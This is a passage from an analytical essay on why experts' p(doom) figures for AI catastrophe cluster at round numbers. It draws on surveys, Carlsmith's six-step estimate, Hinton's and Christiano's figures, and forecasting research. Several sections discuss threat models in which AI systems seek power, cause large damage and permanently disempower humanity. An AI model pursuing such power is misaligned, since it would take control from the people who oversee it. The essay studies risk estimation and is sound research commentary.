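A product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus replied that the alternatives to numbers are worse. When 23 NATO officers put numbers on common phrases for likelihood, their answers varied widely. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves favour policies that would help "even if the risk is negligible", and a reader can't tell whether that means one in a thousand or one in a billion. Estimates can also be useful without a clear set of past cases. In December 2021 Metaculus forecasters gave a 34 percent chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The figure rose to 45 percent in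 late January and 70 percent by 11 February, while some commentators were still predicting no invasion. Russia invaded on 24 February.

This is a good defence of putting numbers on unusual events, but it doesn't show that p(doom) figures are accurate, because the Ukraine question had an answer within weeks. Rounding also removes some of the benefit of using numbers. In the reply's example, a worried person who largely expected a major AI-enabled cyberattack would move from 10 to 10.2 percent after one happened. If they rounded to the nearest whole percent, they would report 10 both times.

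### Reporting ignorance separately

A single probability can't show whether the person giving it has a lot of evidence or almost none. In May 2026, Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group, proposed in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that experts report the probability and the amount of evidence behind it separately. His method comes from Dempster-Shafer theory, a mathematical treatment of incomplete evidence.

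Lohn gives the example of a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. Belief, in his technical sense, is how strongly the evidence supports a star on the next roll, which is 1/6 because only one side is known to have a star. Plausibility is what remains after subtracting the evidence against a star, which is 4/6 because two sides are known to be blank. The gap of 3/6 between them is ignorance. If asked for a probability, the person might reasonably say 1/3, the share of stars among the sides they have seen.

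For AI risk, an expert would divide a total of 1 among evidence for catastrophe, evidence against it and ignorance. The probability is the evidence for catastrophe divided by the sum of the evidence for and against. Lohn applies this to a study in which a group of people concerned about AI gave a probability of 0.25. Two very different states of evidence fit that figure:

| State of evidence | For (belief) | Against | Ignorance | Plausibility | Probability |
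|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Almost none | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.997 | 0.25 |

Two experts can give a policymaker the same probability and mean different things. One with complete evidence means that catastrophe is fairly unlikely, while one with almost none means that hardly anything supports it or rules it out. In one study, a group of sceptics gave 0.001 and another group gave 0.25. Lohn shows that the two groups could see equally strong evidence for catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence against it and how much they don't know.

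The formula also shows why a person with little evidence might round. Suppose an expert assigns 0.001 to catastrophe, 0.009 to no catastrophe and the remaining 0.99 to ignorance. The probability of catastrophe is then 10 percent. It would be 18 percent if the first number were 0.002, and about 5 percent if it were 0.0005. These differences are too small for anyone to judge, but they move the probability across much of the range in which people argue about AI risk. If the expert had complete evidence and assigned 0.1 to catastrophe and 0.9 to no catastrophe, adding 0.001 to the first number would barely change the probability.

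Lohn acknowledges that belief and plausibility are also attempts to quantify the unknowable, and that analysts have had less practice with them than with probabilities. Combining experts' judgments is particularly difficult. If two experts are 15 and 20 percent certain of catastrophe and ignorant about the rest, their combined belief is 32 percent. If they instead count the rest as evidence against catastrophe, one standard rule gives about 4 percent. People would probably also use round numbers when asked for belief and plausibility.

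Lohn's proposal would make the vague-belief view testable. He wants policymakers to keep asking for a probability, and also to ask how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against it. If vagueness makes people round, those who report the most ignorance should also give the roundest probabilities. Lohn had not yet seen anyone apply these measures to AI risk.

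## The view that a round number says the risk is not negligible

A speaker's wish to be understood in a particular way might explain why they say 10 percent rather than 3 or 30, which a vague belief can't explain. On this view, speakers expect listeners to sort any probability into one of a few classes: too small to matter, small but worth acting on, serious, or about as likely as not. If listeners react the same way to 8, 10 and 12 percent, a speaker can choose 10, the simplest, without being understood differently. Hardly anyone says 7 percent, because listeners would conclude no more from it than from 5 or 10.

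The stated number can also differ from what the person believes by much more than rounding would explain. Someone who believes 4 percent might say 10 because they want officials to take the risk seriously, and someone who believes 50 percent might say 10 to avoid sounding like a crank. One participant in an online argument about p(doom) described adjusting the answer to the listener. Their full answer involved branching universes, but they tell an average person only that the risk is more than 1 percent, and add that a passenger plane with a 1 percent chance of crashing would not take off.

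### What 1, 5, 10 and 50 percent might mean

If people use round numbers as messages, each number should have a fairly stable meaning. Presumably, 1 percent would mean "small, but enough to act on", 5 percent "not trivial", 10 percent "serious" and 50 percent "could go either way".

People mostly use 1 percent in this sense when they argue about how much risk is tolerable. With about 8 billion people alive, a 1 percent chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, has argued that even a 1 percent chance would be unacceptable. His own estimate of the probability of a catastrophic outcome was around 20 percent in 2023, according to *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a collection of quotations on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Listing 1 percent as his p(doom) would therefore understate it by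 a factor of 20. The same argument works at 0.1 percent, which still amounts to 8 million expected deaths. One percent is probably just the smallest figure that most people use in conversation.

The meaning of 5 percent varies more. Grace and colleagues, reporting on ESPAI, call a chance of 5 percent or more "nontrivial". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI write on their book's website that even a 5 percent chance of killing everyone is cause for "extreme alarm", and far more than enough to justify shutting down the whole field. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, used the number more loosely, as the low end of a guess. When an interviewer asked him in 2011 about the chance of human extinction from badly designed AI, he answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

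Hubinger's "more than 10 percent" fits "serious" well. In the post quoted in Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?*, he introduced the figure with "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" A lower limit suits a warning because it means the risk exceeds a level that readers should already find alarming. According to GDN Online, he also called the risk from existing models low and said he was worried about future systems that improve themselves. These remarks don't explain why his limit is 10 percent rather than 5 or 15.

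Emad Mostaque, founder of Stability AI, is the clearest example at 50 percent. In 2024 he gave his p(doom) as 50 percent and called the outcome "a coin toss", reasoning that systems more capable than humans will probably end up running critical infrastructure. He set no time limit. Because he gave a reason, his 50 percent looks more like a claim of even odds than the "I don't know" that some survey respondents mean by that number.

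Dario Amodei's figure isn't on the list. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said at an event in 2025 that there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly", according to Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?* If he had wanted to say only that the risk is not negligible, 10 percent would have been enough. He may have wanted to send a stronger message, or he may believe that the chance is about one in four. His phrase could also cover disasters short of extinction, so his 25 percent and Hubinger's 10 may not be estimates of the same event.

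When speakers comment on their own numbers, they mostly describe them as guesses. Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind, asked for the chance that she would die from AI before 2100, said "off the top of my head" that it was 20 percent "or something". Such remarks fit the vague-belief view better than the view discussed here. But a speaker who chose a number for its effect would have little reason to admit it, so the lack of admissions is only weak evidence against this view.

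### Hinton's two figures

The best-documented gap between someone's public and private estimates is that of Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks. At first he avoided giving a number. In the interview quoted in *Geoffrey Hinton—Full "not inconceivable" quote*, the interviewer pressed him for the chance that AI wipes out humanity. He laughed and said it was somewhere between 0 and 100 percent, then settled on "not inconceivable", which is what a round number means on this view.

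By 2024 he was using two numbers. He said he actually thought the risk was more than 50 percent, but that he doesn't say so because other people think it is lower. He added that 10 to 20 percent is a plausible figure that takes into account the opinions of everybody he knows.

He may give the lower figure because listeners will find it more credible, or he may have lowered his estimate out of respect for his colleagues' opinions, which is a normal way to form a belief. Suppose his own reasoning gives 50 percent, his colleagues' average is 5 percent, and he gives his own reasoning a quarter of the weight. His estimate would be 0.25 × 50 + 0.75 × 5, or about 16 percent. In that case, 10 to 20 percent is his considered estimate, and "more than 50" is what he would believe if he ignored everyone else. Averaging his public figure with his colleagues' figures would then count their opinions twice.

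His later remarks make the number sound less considered. In a June 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), he said it was extreme to think that people will always stay in control, or to be confident, as Yudkowsky is, that AI will kill everyone. He said he didn't know where between these views the probability lies, and that the 10 to 20 percent he often gives is "just gut". In other remarks, quoted by Fortune, he defended a far wider range, saying that the chance of an AI takeover is very likely more than 1 percent and very likely less than 99, and called 10 to 20 percent a "wild guess".

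Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 set off a public argument about extinction, thinks insiders often state a lower probability in public than they believe. According to The Washington Times (2026), he wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear privately.

Others suspect the opposite. Some cynics quoted by the L.A. Times think that the big AI companies stress the dangers to attract regulation that would keep out new competitors. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* replies that warnings that might lead to pauses are very bad marketing for a company, though speaking out can help an individual's career. Coxon told Axios that he left Anthropic two months before his equity would have vested. Nobody can correct for a speaker's shading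 of a number without knowing whether the speaker raised or lowered it.

### Ten percent outside the laboratory

A message works only if the speaker and the audience understand it the same way. The audience grew suddenly in September 2026, when Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views on X, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Hubinger's reply introduced p(doom) to people who had never heard of it.

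Axios explained that researchers can use 10 percent as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. People outside the field compare it with the risks they accept from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor, and almost nobody would board a plane with a one-in-ten chance of disaster. A researcher who says 10 percent to mean "we really don't know" may therefore alarm the public much more than intended. Hubinger clearly meant to raise an alarm, but not everyone at a laboratory who says 10 percent means it as a warning.

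Some of his colleagues and peers warned the public without giving a number. Samuel Marks of Anthropic wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that more senior employees are generally more concerned, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on alignment, spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. In 2023 Christiano had given a 20 percent chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, and 46 percent that humanity irreversibly messes up its future in that time. He could still tell a large audience that the risk is not negligible without using a number.

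A percentage looks more rigorous than the phrase "meaningful risk". Big Technology objects that it makes guesswork "seem math-based". Michael Vermeer, who studies the security risks of new technologies at the research organisation RAND, similarly thinks people present extinction predictions as quantitative forecasts by qualified experts when they are "better understood as prophecies" (*No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). If these critics are right, a speaker who wants to be taken seriously has a reason to give a number even when words would be more honest.

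### How surveys reinforce the meanings

Survey reports use some round numbers as thresholds. The website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book opens its collection with the share of researchers in the 2022 ESPAI who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 percent chance, and Grace and colleagues featured the corresponding shares prominently in their summary of the 2023 survey. Readers learn from such summaries that worry about AI becomes noteworthy at 10 percent.

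According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, headlines in January 2024 reported the median answer from a survey of researchers as a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He objected that the survey focuses on how much people should worry instead of on careful risk analysis, and he doubted that most respondents were doing one.

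Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. Her defence is reasonable, but it partly supports Dietterich's description, because concern is an attitude. If respondents took the survey question to be about their attitude, 5 percent might mean "somewhat worried" and 10 percent "quite worried". But the survey asked for a probability, and Dietterich can't report from his own experience how people arrived at one.

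### P(doom) as a badge

A number that expresses an attitude can also show which group a person belongs to. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* mocks employees of AI companies for introducing themselves as "an under 10% guy" or "an over 10% guy", and imagines that a few choose 27 percent "just to be cheeky or stand out". If people use p(doom) to signal their group, counts of round numbers are harder to interpret, because an unusual figure may be as much for show as a round one.

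Yudkowsky has advised against exchanging p(doom) figures, though some people wrongly credit him with starting the habit. He would rather ask people what minimum policy they think would be necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction. Their answers show how they think the danger works, which a percentage doesn't. *If Anyone Builds It* gives the example of two people with a high p(doom), one who thinks the world can't prevent a catastrophe and one who thinks it could but won't. According to the website, people in Silicon Valley trade the numbers "like baseball cards", and so lose sight of what even 5 percent would mean.

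Critics of his alternative asked whether the policy he had in mind was a treaty, a national regulator's rules, or the decisions of the people who run the laboratories. Several measures might also be sufficient together when none would be alone. And since any policy would leave some risk, anyone answering the question has to decide whether "prevent" means reducing the chance of extinction to 10 percent, 1 percent or less, which requires the kind of numbers the question was supposed to replace.

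Others defended p(doom) because words can obscure a person's view even more than numbers do. An AI safety researcher may seem cheerful and call the risk "high", as a climate scientist might, while believing that everyone will most likely die. Asking for a number usually reveals this belief.

Liron Shapira, who regularly asks guests for their p(doom) on his interview show *Doom Debates*, defends the question while conceding that it reveals little. If nearly everyone's estimate were between 10 and 90 percent, he would agree that arguing over 30 versus 70 is a waste of time. But more than a third of his guests don't accept that range, and either dispute the question itself or give a figure such as 0.1 percent. In a debate between the physicist Max Tegmark and the policy writer Dean Ball, he found their disagreement much clearer once Tegmark had said more than 90 percent and Ball less than 0.1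 percent.

He estimates that the question yields about one bit of information, the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. His estimate is close, because if a third of guests are outside the range, learning whether a particular guest is inside it provides about 0.92 bits.

Most rounding doesn't change a guest's class. A guest who believes 33 percent and says 30, for example, stays in the same one. Rounding matters more at 10 percent, which is both the edge of Shapira's range and one of the most common answers. A guest who believes 7 percent and says 10 is put in the wrong class. People also disagree about where the edge should be. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who put the probability of doom at 70 percent in 2023, considered anyone below about 20 percent very unreasonable, so an answer of 10 percent would fall within Shapira's range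 but below Kokotajlo's cutoff.

### Public and anonymous answers

If speakers choose round numbers for their listeners, round numbers should be more common in public statements than in anonymous survey answers. There are too few public statements to tell. In the book website's collection, six current estimates are given as single numbers, and all but Christiano's 46 are multiples of 10. Of the listed answers to Bensinger's survey, 63 percent were multiples of 10. If the true share were also 63 percent for public statements, six independent statements would include at least five multiples of 10 about 28 percent of the time. The website also selected its quotations to show that experts are worried, so they are not a random sample.

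Even anonymous answers cluster heavily at round numbers. Hardly anyone in the 2022 ESPAI answered between 5 and 10 percent, although nobody's reputation depended on the answer. The rounding in the Health and Retirement Study is weaker evidence about AI, but it shows that people round even when they have no wish to influence a debate.

ESPAI's respondents may still have thought about how others would read their answers. Someone who knows that the results will be reported as the share of answers at 10 percent or above, and who wants to be counted among the worried, has a reason to type 10 instead of 8. This can't easily explain the gap in 2022, because the much-quoted share was calculated from that year's answers, so respondents had not seen it. It could have affected the later surveys.

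Hinton's case also suggests that people don't use round numbers only for the sake of an audience. Concern for his audience might explain why he usually says 10 to 20 percent instead of more than 50, but the figure he says he holds back is also round. A survey team could measure how much of the rounding is meant for an audience. It would tell a random half of its respondents that it will publish their answers under their names, keep the other half anonymous, and compare how often each half gives round numbers.

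## The view that a round number is a considered estimate

Some people who say 10 percent have thought hard about the question and believe the chance is roughly one in ten. On this view, they round for the same reason that someone who has paced out a garden calls it 20 metres long rather than 19.6. The extra digit would suggest more precision than pacing allows. They say 10 percent rather than 3 or 30 because their reasoning led them to a figure near 10.

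Few people publish the reasons for their estimates, so outsiders usually can't tell a considered 10 percent from a casual one. When someone does publish them, a reader can redo the calculation and judge how much the result should be rounded.

### Carlsmith's six steps

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joe Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance that AI systems seeking power over people cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He considered systems that beat the best humans at tasks such as research, strategy or persuasion, make plans, and understand what they would gain from power. He split the estimate into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones come true. The last two columns below show the final product if that step's probability alone were 5 points lower or higher. All figures are percentages.

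| Step | Probability | Running product | 5 points lower | 5 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65 | 65 | 4.7 | 5.5 |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80 | 52 | 4.8 | 5.5 |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40 | 20.8 | 4.5 | 5.8 |
| Some seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65 | 13.5 | 4.7 | 5.5 |
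| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40 | 5.4 | 4.5 | 5.8 |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95 | 5.1 | 4.9 | 5.4 |

The product is 5.14 percent, which Carlsmith reported as about 5 percent. He would have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six steps, but he called that adjustment unprincipled and wrote that small differences are "in the noise anyway".

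All six inputs are multiples of 5. If each is accurate only to the nearest 5, the product could be anything from 3.9 to 6.6 percent, and it reaches those limits only if every rounding error goes in the same direction. Every value in that range rounds to 5 percent when rounded to the nearest 5. "About 5 percent" is therefore roughly as precise as the inputs support, and 5.14 would be far more precise than they support. Lowering all six inputs by a full 5 points gives 3.0 percent, and raising them all by 5 points gives 8.4 percent.

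Carlsmith also tried a version with three steps, at 65, 35 and 20 percent. Their product is 4.55 percent, which he again gave as about 5 percent. The shorter version doesn't require strong incentives, so it covers every scenario in the longer one and possibly more. Its probability should therefore be at least as high, but it is 0.6 points lower. The mismatch probably reflects only coarse inputs, and rounding both products to 5 percent removes it.

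Rounding is one of the smaller sources of error. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the steps, the result ranged from about 1 to about 40 percent. Even his central estimate varied between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. He asked readers to hold the numbers "very lightly", and gave them because a phrase like "significant risk" would have conveyed less of what he thought.

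Carlsmith also discussed ways the method could mislead. People may hesitate to give any step a very high probability, so each extra step lowers the total. Someone who believes each of six steps is 97 percent likely should get a total of 83 percent, but if they cap each step at 90 percent, they get 53 percent. He also worried that his estimate could be pushed upward, because the people he talked to most about AI risk were mostly people who already took it seriously.

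An advantage of separate steps is that other people can disagree with one of them in particular. The forecasting company Good Judgment later asked superforecasters for their own probabilities on Carlsmith's premises, as he describes in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*

By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his estimate from 5 percent to more than 10 percent. He explained in a later essay that he had put 65 percent on the relevant systems existing by 2070, so an overall risk of 5 percent implied a risk of only about 8 percent once they did exist. He would then have been about 92 percent sure that humanity would survive with its future intact, even with machines that outstrip people in science, strategy and persuasion, and he realised that he expected to be more frightened than that.

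Rounding can't account for the revision, because adding 5 percentage points to the probability of every step gives only 8.4 percent. The original 5 percent was as carefully considered as any p(doom) figure, but within about a year Carlsmith thought it too low by at least a factor of two. The new figure is harder to examine, because "more than 10 percent" is a lower limit and the note announcing it gives no new probabilities for the steps.

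### Estimates left unrounded

Paul Christiano's figures from 2023 look much more exact. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 percent, the sum of 15 percent for a takeover by systems that humans build and 7 percent for a later takeover by smarter systems that those systems build. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* breaks down the 22 percent in charts. Takeover accounts for 11 points of the 20 percent quoted earlier for the death of most humans within ten years of powerful AI. His 46 percent for an irreversibly messed-up future also includes causes other than takeover.

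Christiano called his probabilities best guesses and wrote that he might say 50 percent one day, 66 the next and 33 the day after. He advised readers to treat the figures as having "0.5 significant figures".

Christiano's caveat about half a significant figure is a joke, but it works surprisingly well if taken literally. With two significant figures, a person can choose among 90 values, from 10 to 99. With one, there are nine, from 10 to 90. Dropping a figure divides the number of choices by ten, so dropping another half divides it by about 3.2, which leaves roughly three. The obvious three are 10, 20 and 50. On that reading, his 22 becomes 20 and his 46 becomes 50, so his list ends up as the round numbers that most people give in the first place.

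He did the rounding himself on the podcast *Bankless*. Al-Sibai's *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There's a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse* quotes him as giving "something like a 10-20 percent chance" of an AI takeover with many or most humans dead, though the headline uses only the top of the range. The nearest figure on his written list is 11 percent, but it covers only the first ten years and requires that most people die. Whether he seems to round his p(doom) therefore depends on which source a reader uses.

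Another researcher who wrote a similar list arrived at 24 percent for takeover, close to Christiano's 22. He guessed that the match mostly showed how little explicit probabilities convey on this subject, and he didn't treat it as confirmation.

Exact-looking figures can also come entirely from round ones. A reviewer of Carlsmith's report assigned probabilities of 85, 95 and 95 percent to three steps and gave a total of more than 77 percent. Hardly anyone would choose 77 as a lower limit directly. It is the product of the three round numbers, 76.7 percent, rounded to the nearest percent.

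A June 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum goes further, with a p(doom) of 2.76 percent for the period to 2040. Its author took eleven claims from Liron Shapira's debate show, each of which would undercut the case for doom, and gave most of them a probability. The author put 15 percent on human-level AI not arriving by 2040, 30 percent on intelligence bringing moral goodness, 20 percent on researchers being able to align superhuman systems, and 1 percent on several others, then combined these in a flowchart to get 30.63 percent.

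The author then multiplied 30.63 percent by 0.75 because past predictions of doom have failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters are mostly unworried, and by 0.6 because AI developers and governments are carrying on. The result is 2.76 percent.

The result depends heavily on those choices. With 0.3 in place of 0.2 for the superforecasters, the answer is 4.1 percent, and with 0.1 it is 1.4 percent. The author also misapplies the three adjustments, calling them Bayes factors but multiplying the probability by them, when a Bayes factor multiplies the odds. A probability of 30.63 percent is odds of about 0.44 to 1. Multiplying by the three factors gives odds of 0.040 to 1, or a probability of 3.8 percent. The published figure, though stated to a hundredth of a percentage point, is therefore about one point too low on the author's own assumptions.

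The author acknowledged that the inputs were weak, that several came from "vibes", and that they had already believed the answer was between 1 and 5 percent. A commenter suspected that the author might have made different adjustments if the flowchart had given a different result. "About 3 percent" or "1 to 5 percent" would have described the author's state of knowledge better than 2.76 percent does.

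In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates calculated a risk of about 1.6 percent but warned that averages mislead when the inputs are uncertain by several orders of magnitude, and preferred to show the whole distribution. Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps, and each is independently equally likely to have a true chance of 10 percent or 90 percent. The average risk is 25 percent, but the risk is 1 percent in a quarter of cases, 9 percent in half of them and 81 percent in the remaining quarter, so it is below 10 percent in three cases out of four. Reporting only the average loses far more information than rounding it from 24 to 25 percent would.

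How round a number is doesn't reliably show how precisely its author knows the risk or how much thought went into the estimate. Carlsmith's 5 percent has more reasoning behind it than the 2.76 percent figure, and Christiano's 22 percent is no more exact than his "10-20" percent.

### Whether finer numbers carry information

If forecasters can't distinguish a 60 percent chance from a 65 percent chance, rounding loses no information. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) tested this on 888,328 forecasts about world politics, made by 1,832 people on 380 yes-or-no questions. The forecasts came from the Good Judgment Project, which took part in forecasting tournaments that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Volunteers gave percentages for questions such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a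 certain date. The project assigned some forecasters at random to teams, and some to an hour of training in probability. At the end of each year, it named the most accurate 2 percent superforecasters.

Friedman and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives a 60 percent chance that Bashar al-Assad loses power in Syria by the end of 2018 scores 0.16 (0.4 squared) if he does and 0.36 (0.6 squared) if he doesn't. Lower scores are better, and over many questions people do best by stating exactly what they believe.

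The forecasters used whatever percentages they liked. Friedman and colleagues then rounded the forecasts by dividing the scale into bins and moving each forecast to the middle of its bin. With three equal bins, everything from 67 to 100 percent became 83.3. The bins imitated the language of intelligence reports. Two bins correspond to saying only that analysts "judge" something to be true, three bins to low, moderate and high confidence, and seven bins to official lists of phrases such as "very unlikely". One seven-bin scale has equal steps, while the official 2015 scale has narrower bins at the two ends. The table gives each group's average score before rounding and the average percentage by which rounding worsened it.

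| Group | Score before rounding | 7 unequal bins | 7 equal bins | 3 bins | 2 bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 0.153 | 0.7 | 1.9 | 11.8 | 31.4 |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.9 | 15.0 |
| Trained, in teams | 0.136 | 0.8 | 3.3 | 17.8 | 48.6 |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 6.1 | 40.4 | 236.1 | 562.0 |

Very coarse rounding made everyone's forecasts less accurate. With seven bins, most people lost little accuracy, but superforecasters still lost a good deal. Their largest percentage losses are partly due to how good their scores were to begin with. If someone gives 1 percent to an event that doesn't happen, the score is 0.0001. Moving the forecast to 7.1 percent, the middle of the lowest of seven equal bins, raises the score to 0.0051, about fifty times as high, though both scores are excellent. The superforecasters' median losses are smaller, at 1.7, 10.2,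 54.7 and 141.7 percent across the four scales.

The lowest of the seven equal bins, from 0 to 14 percent, matters most for AI risk, since many p(doom) figures fall there. Rounding the forecasts in that bin to 7 percent made superforecasters' scores 86 percent worse on average and 32 percent worse at the median. Across all forecasters, scores became 3.4 percent worse on average but improved by 0.5 percent at the median, apparently because typical forecasters had been a little too confident in their very low numbers. Nobody chooses respondents to AI surveys for their forecasting accuracy, so the result for typical forecasters is probably the better guide to how informative the respondents' small percentages are.

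Friedman and colleagues also looked for the smallest number of bins at which rounding did no measurable harm. For the average superforecaster it was 11.3, or steps of about 9 percentage points. Their simplest regression gives about four for an average forecaster outside that group. An earlier analysis of the tournament's forecasts had found that rounding to the nearest 10 points made superforecasters' forecasts measurably worse, while rounding to the nearest 5 apparently did not. Rounding other people's forecasts to the nearest 10 did no measurable harm.

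These thresholds are minimums, because a small loss can be detected only across a large number of forecasts. People who had answered more questions tended to have higher thresholds. Still, for questions like these, the detected loss from using multiples of 5 is very small.

The forecasters seem to have worked that way too. Although the project scored their forecasts, 49 percent were multiples of 10 and another 25 percent were other multiples of 5. The total of 74 percent is close to the 79 percent among the listed answers to Bensinger's survey. People who are trying to be accurate evidently also round most of the time, so a round p(doom) is not a sign of carelessness.

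After allowing for overall accuracy, Friedman and colleagues found that people who avoided multiples of 10 more often were not reliably better at making fine distinctions than people who used them. Training and working in a team did help, but education and skill with numbers made no clear difference.

It is doubtful how far any of this applies to AI catastrophe. Forecasters made their predictions an average of 76 days before a question closed, and Friedman and colleagues say that their data can't show whether precision helps on forecasts that run for several years. Tournament forecasters also learned within months how they had done. Carlsmith's estimate runs to 2070, too late for him or anyone else forecasting now to learn from the result. Parts of it might be scored sooner, such as the step that requires more than $1 trillion of damage, but Carlsmith did not consider his premises precise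 enough for a prediction market.

The study offers even less evidence about whether anyone can tell a 5 percent risk from a 7 percent one. If the true chance is 7 percent, a person who says 5 has an expected Brier score only 0.0004 worse than a person who says 7, while the difference between their scores on a single question varies by about 0.01 through luck. A scorer would need about 2,600 independent questions, each with a true chance of 7 percent, to tell the two forecasters apart with reasonable confidence. The tournament data contain 380 questions of all kinds, and whether AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070 is a single question.

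## What the evidence shows about why people round

In July 2024, the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, asked households in its monthly survey why they round. Dovern and Glas (2025) analysed the answers in *Uncertainty and rounding in expectation surveys*. The survey questions were about inflation, which people see in every shop, so the results are only indirect evidence about p(doom). But the households did have to divide 100 percent among several outcomes, as respondents do in ESPAI's five-outcome question.

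### The reasons German households gave

Each household divided its 100 percent among ranges of possible inflation over the next twelve months. Of 2,972 households, 92 percent used only multiples of 5, and 71 percent used only multiples of 10. Anyone who gave at least one multiple of 5 was eligible for a follow-up, which told them that they appeared to have rounded and asked for the main reason. The 2,174 households that answered it chose from eight options:

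| Main reason for rounding | Share (percent) | Uncertainty compared with the average (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| The rounded values reflect my actual expectations | 41.1 | −0.18 |
| I wanted to simplify my answer | 24.1 | +0.13 |
| I was uncertain about my answer | 14.2 | +0.02 |
| I wanted to save time | 6.6 | −0.01 |
| Another reason | 4.1 | +0.19 |
| I am not familiar with the concept of probability | 3.7 | +0.40 |
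| I would have preferred not to answer | 3.6 | +0.24 |
| I am not familiar with the concept of inflation | 2.6 | +0.30 |

These reasons don't match the three views neatly. About 31 percent rounded for convenience, either to simplify or to save time. About 20 percent were uncertain or didn't know one of the concepts, which fits the vague-belief view. No option mentioned impressing someone else, so at most the 4 percent with "another reason" could have meant that. But a household has little to gain from impressing the Bundesbank with its inflation forecast, so the low figure is almost no evidence about executives who give a p(doom) in an interview.

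The largest group said that the round numbers were their actual expectations. Many of these people probably think in steps of 5 or 10 from the start and never had a finer number to round. If someone assigns percentages to three ranges and could believe any whole percentages, the chance that all three are multiples of 5 is only about 4 percent. A researcher who says 10 percent may also think in these steps, in which case there is no more precise belief, such as 8 or 12 percent, for an analyst to recover.

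### Stated reasons and measured uncertainty

Dovern and Glas measured uncertainty by how widely each household spread its probabilities. They placed each probability at the midpoint of its range and calculated the standard deviation, a measure of typical distance from the mean. For example, someone who puts 25 percent on inflation of 0 to 2 percent, 50 on 2 to 4 and 25 on 4 to 6 has a standard deviation of about 1.4 percentage points. Putting all 100 percent in one range gives a standard deviation of zero. The average standard deviation was 1.64 points.

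Households that rounded tended to be more uncertain. Those whose single best forecast of inflation was a multiple of 5 had a standard deviation 0.92 points higher than otherwise similar households. Among households that assigned probabilities to the same number of ranges, those that gave only multiples of 5 had a standard deviation 0.75 points higher than those that gave none.

But people who said they rounded because they were uncertain were no more uncertain than other rounders. The difference was 0.02 points, with a margin of error of about 0.2, after controlling for age, income, education and other characteristics. The link between rounding and uncertainty was also no stronger among them.

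One explanation is that the two measures capture different kinds of uncertainty. The standard deviation shows how unsure a household is about inflation, while "I was uncertain about my answer" may mean that the person didn't know which probabilities to write down. Someone could be fairly sure that inflation will be between 2 and 4 percent and still not know whether to give that range a probability of 70 or 85 percent. A p(doom) already states how unsure someone is about whether the catastrophe will happen, so only their uncertainty about which number to give can vary separately from the answer.

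People may also misreport their reasons for rounding. Dovern and Glas acknowledge that some households may not know why they rounded, or may justify their numbers afterwards by saying they reflect their expectations. "These are my actual expectations" is a flattering answer because it suggests the person had thought about inflation and reached a view. Admitting to being uncertain, or to not understanding probability, is less comfortable. Women were 13 percentage points less likely than otherwise similar men to choose the flattering answer and 7 points more likely to say they were uncertain. They may have had different reasons, or been more willing to admit uncertainty.

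The self-reports have some value. People who said they had given their actual expectations had a somewhat narrower spread than average, and those unfamiliar with probability had the widest. AI researchers' self-reports could be biased in either direction. Researchers may underreport guessing because experts don't want to admit to it, or overreport it because guessing carries little shame on this subject. Hinton called his own figure "just gut".

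### From a group to one speaker

A correlation between rounding and uncertainty doesn't show why any particular person rounded. Suppose 60 of 100 people who say 10 percent are very unsure, compared with 40 of 100 people who say 9, 11 or 12. Rounding is correlated with uncertainty in this example, but 40 of the people who said 10 are fairly sure. Some of the 60 who are very unsure may also have rounded to save effort, and would have rounded even if they had been certain.

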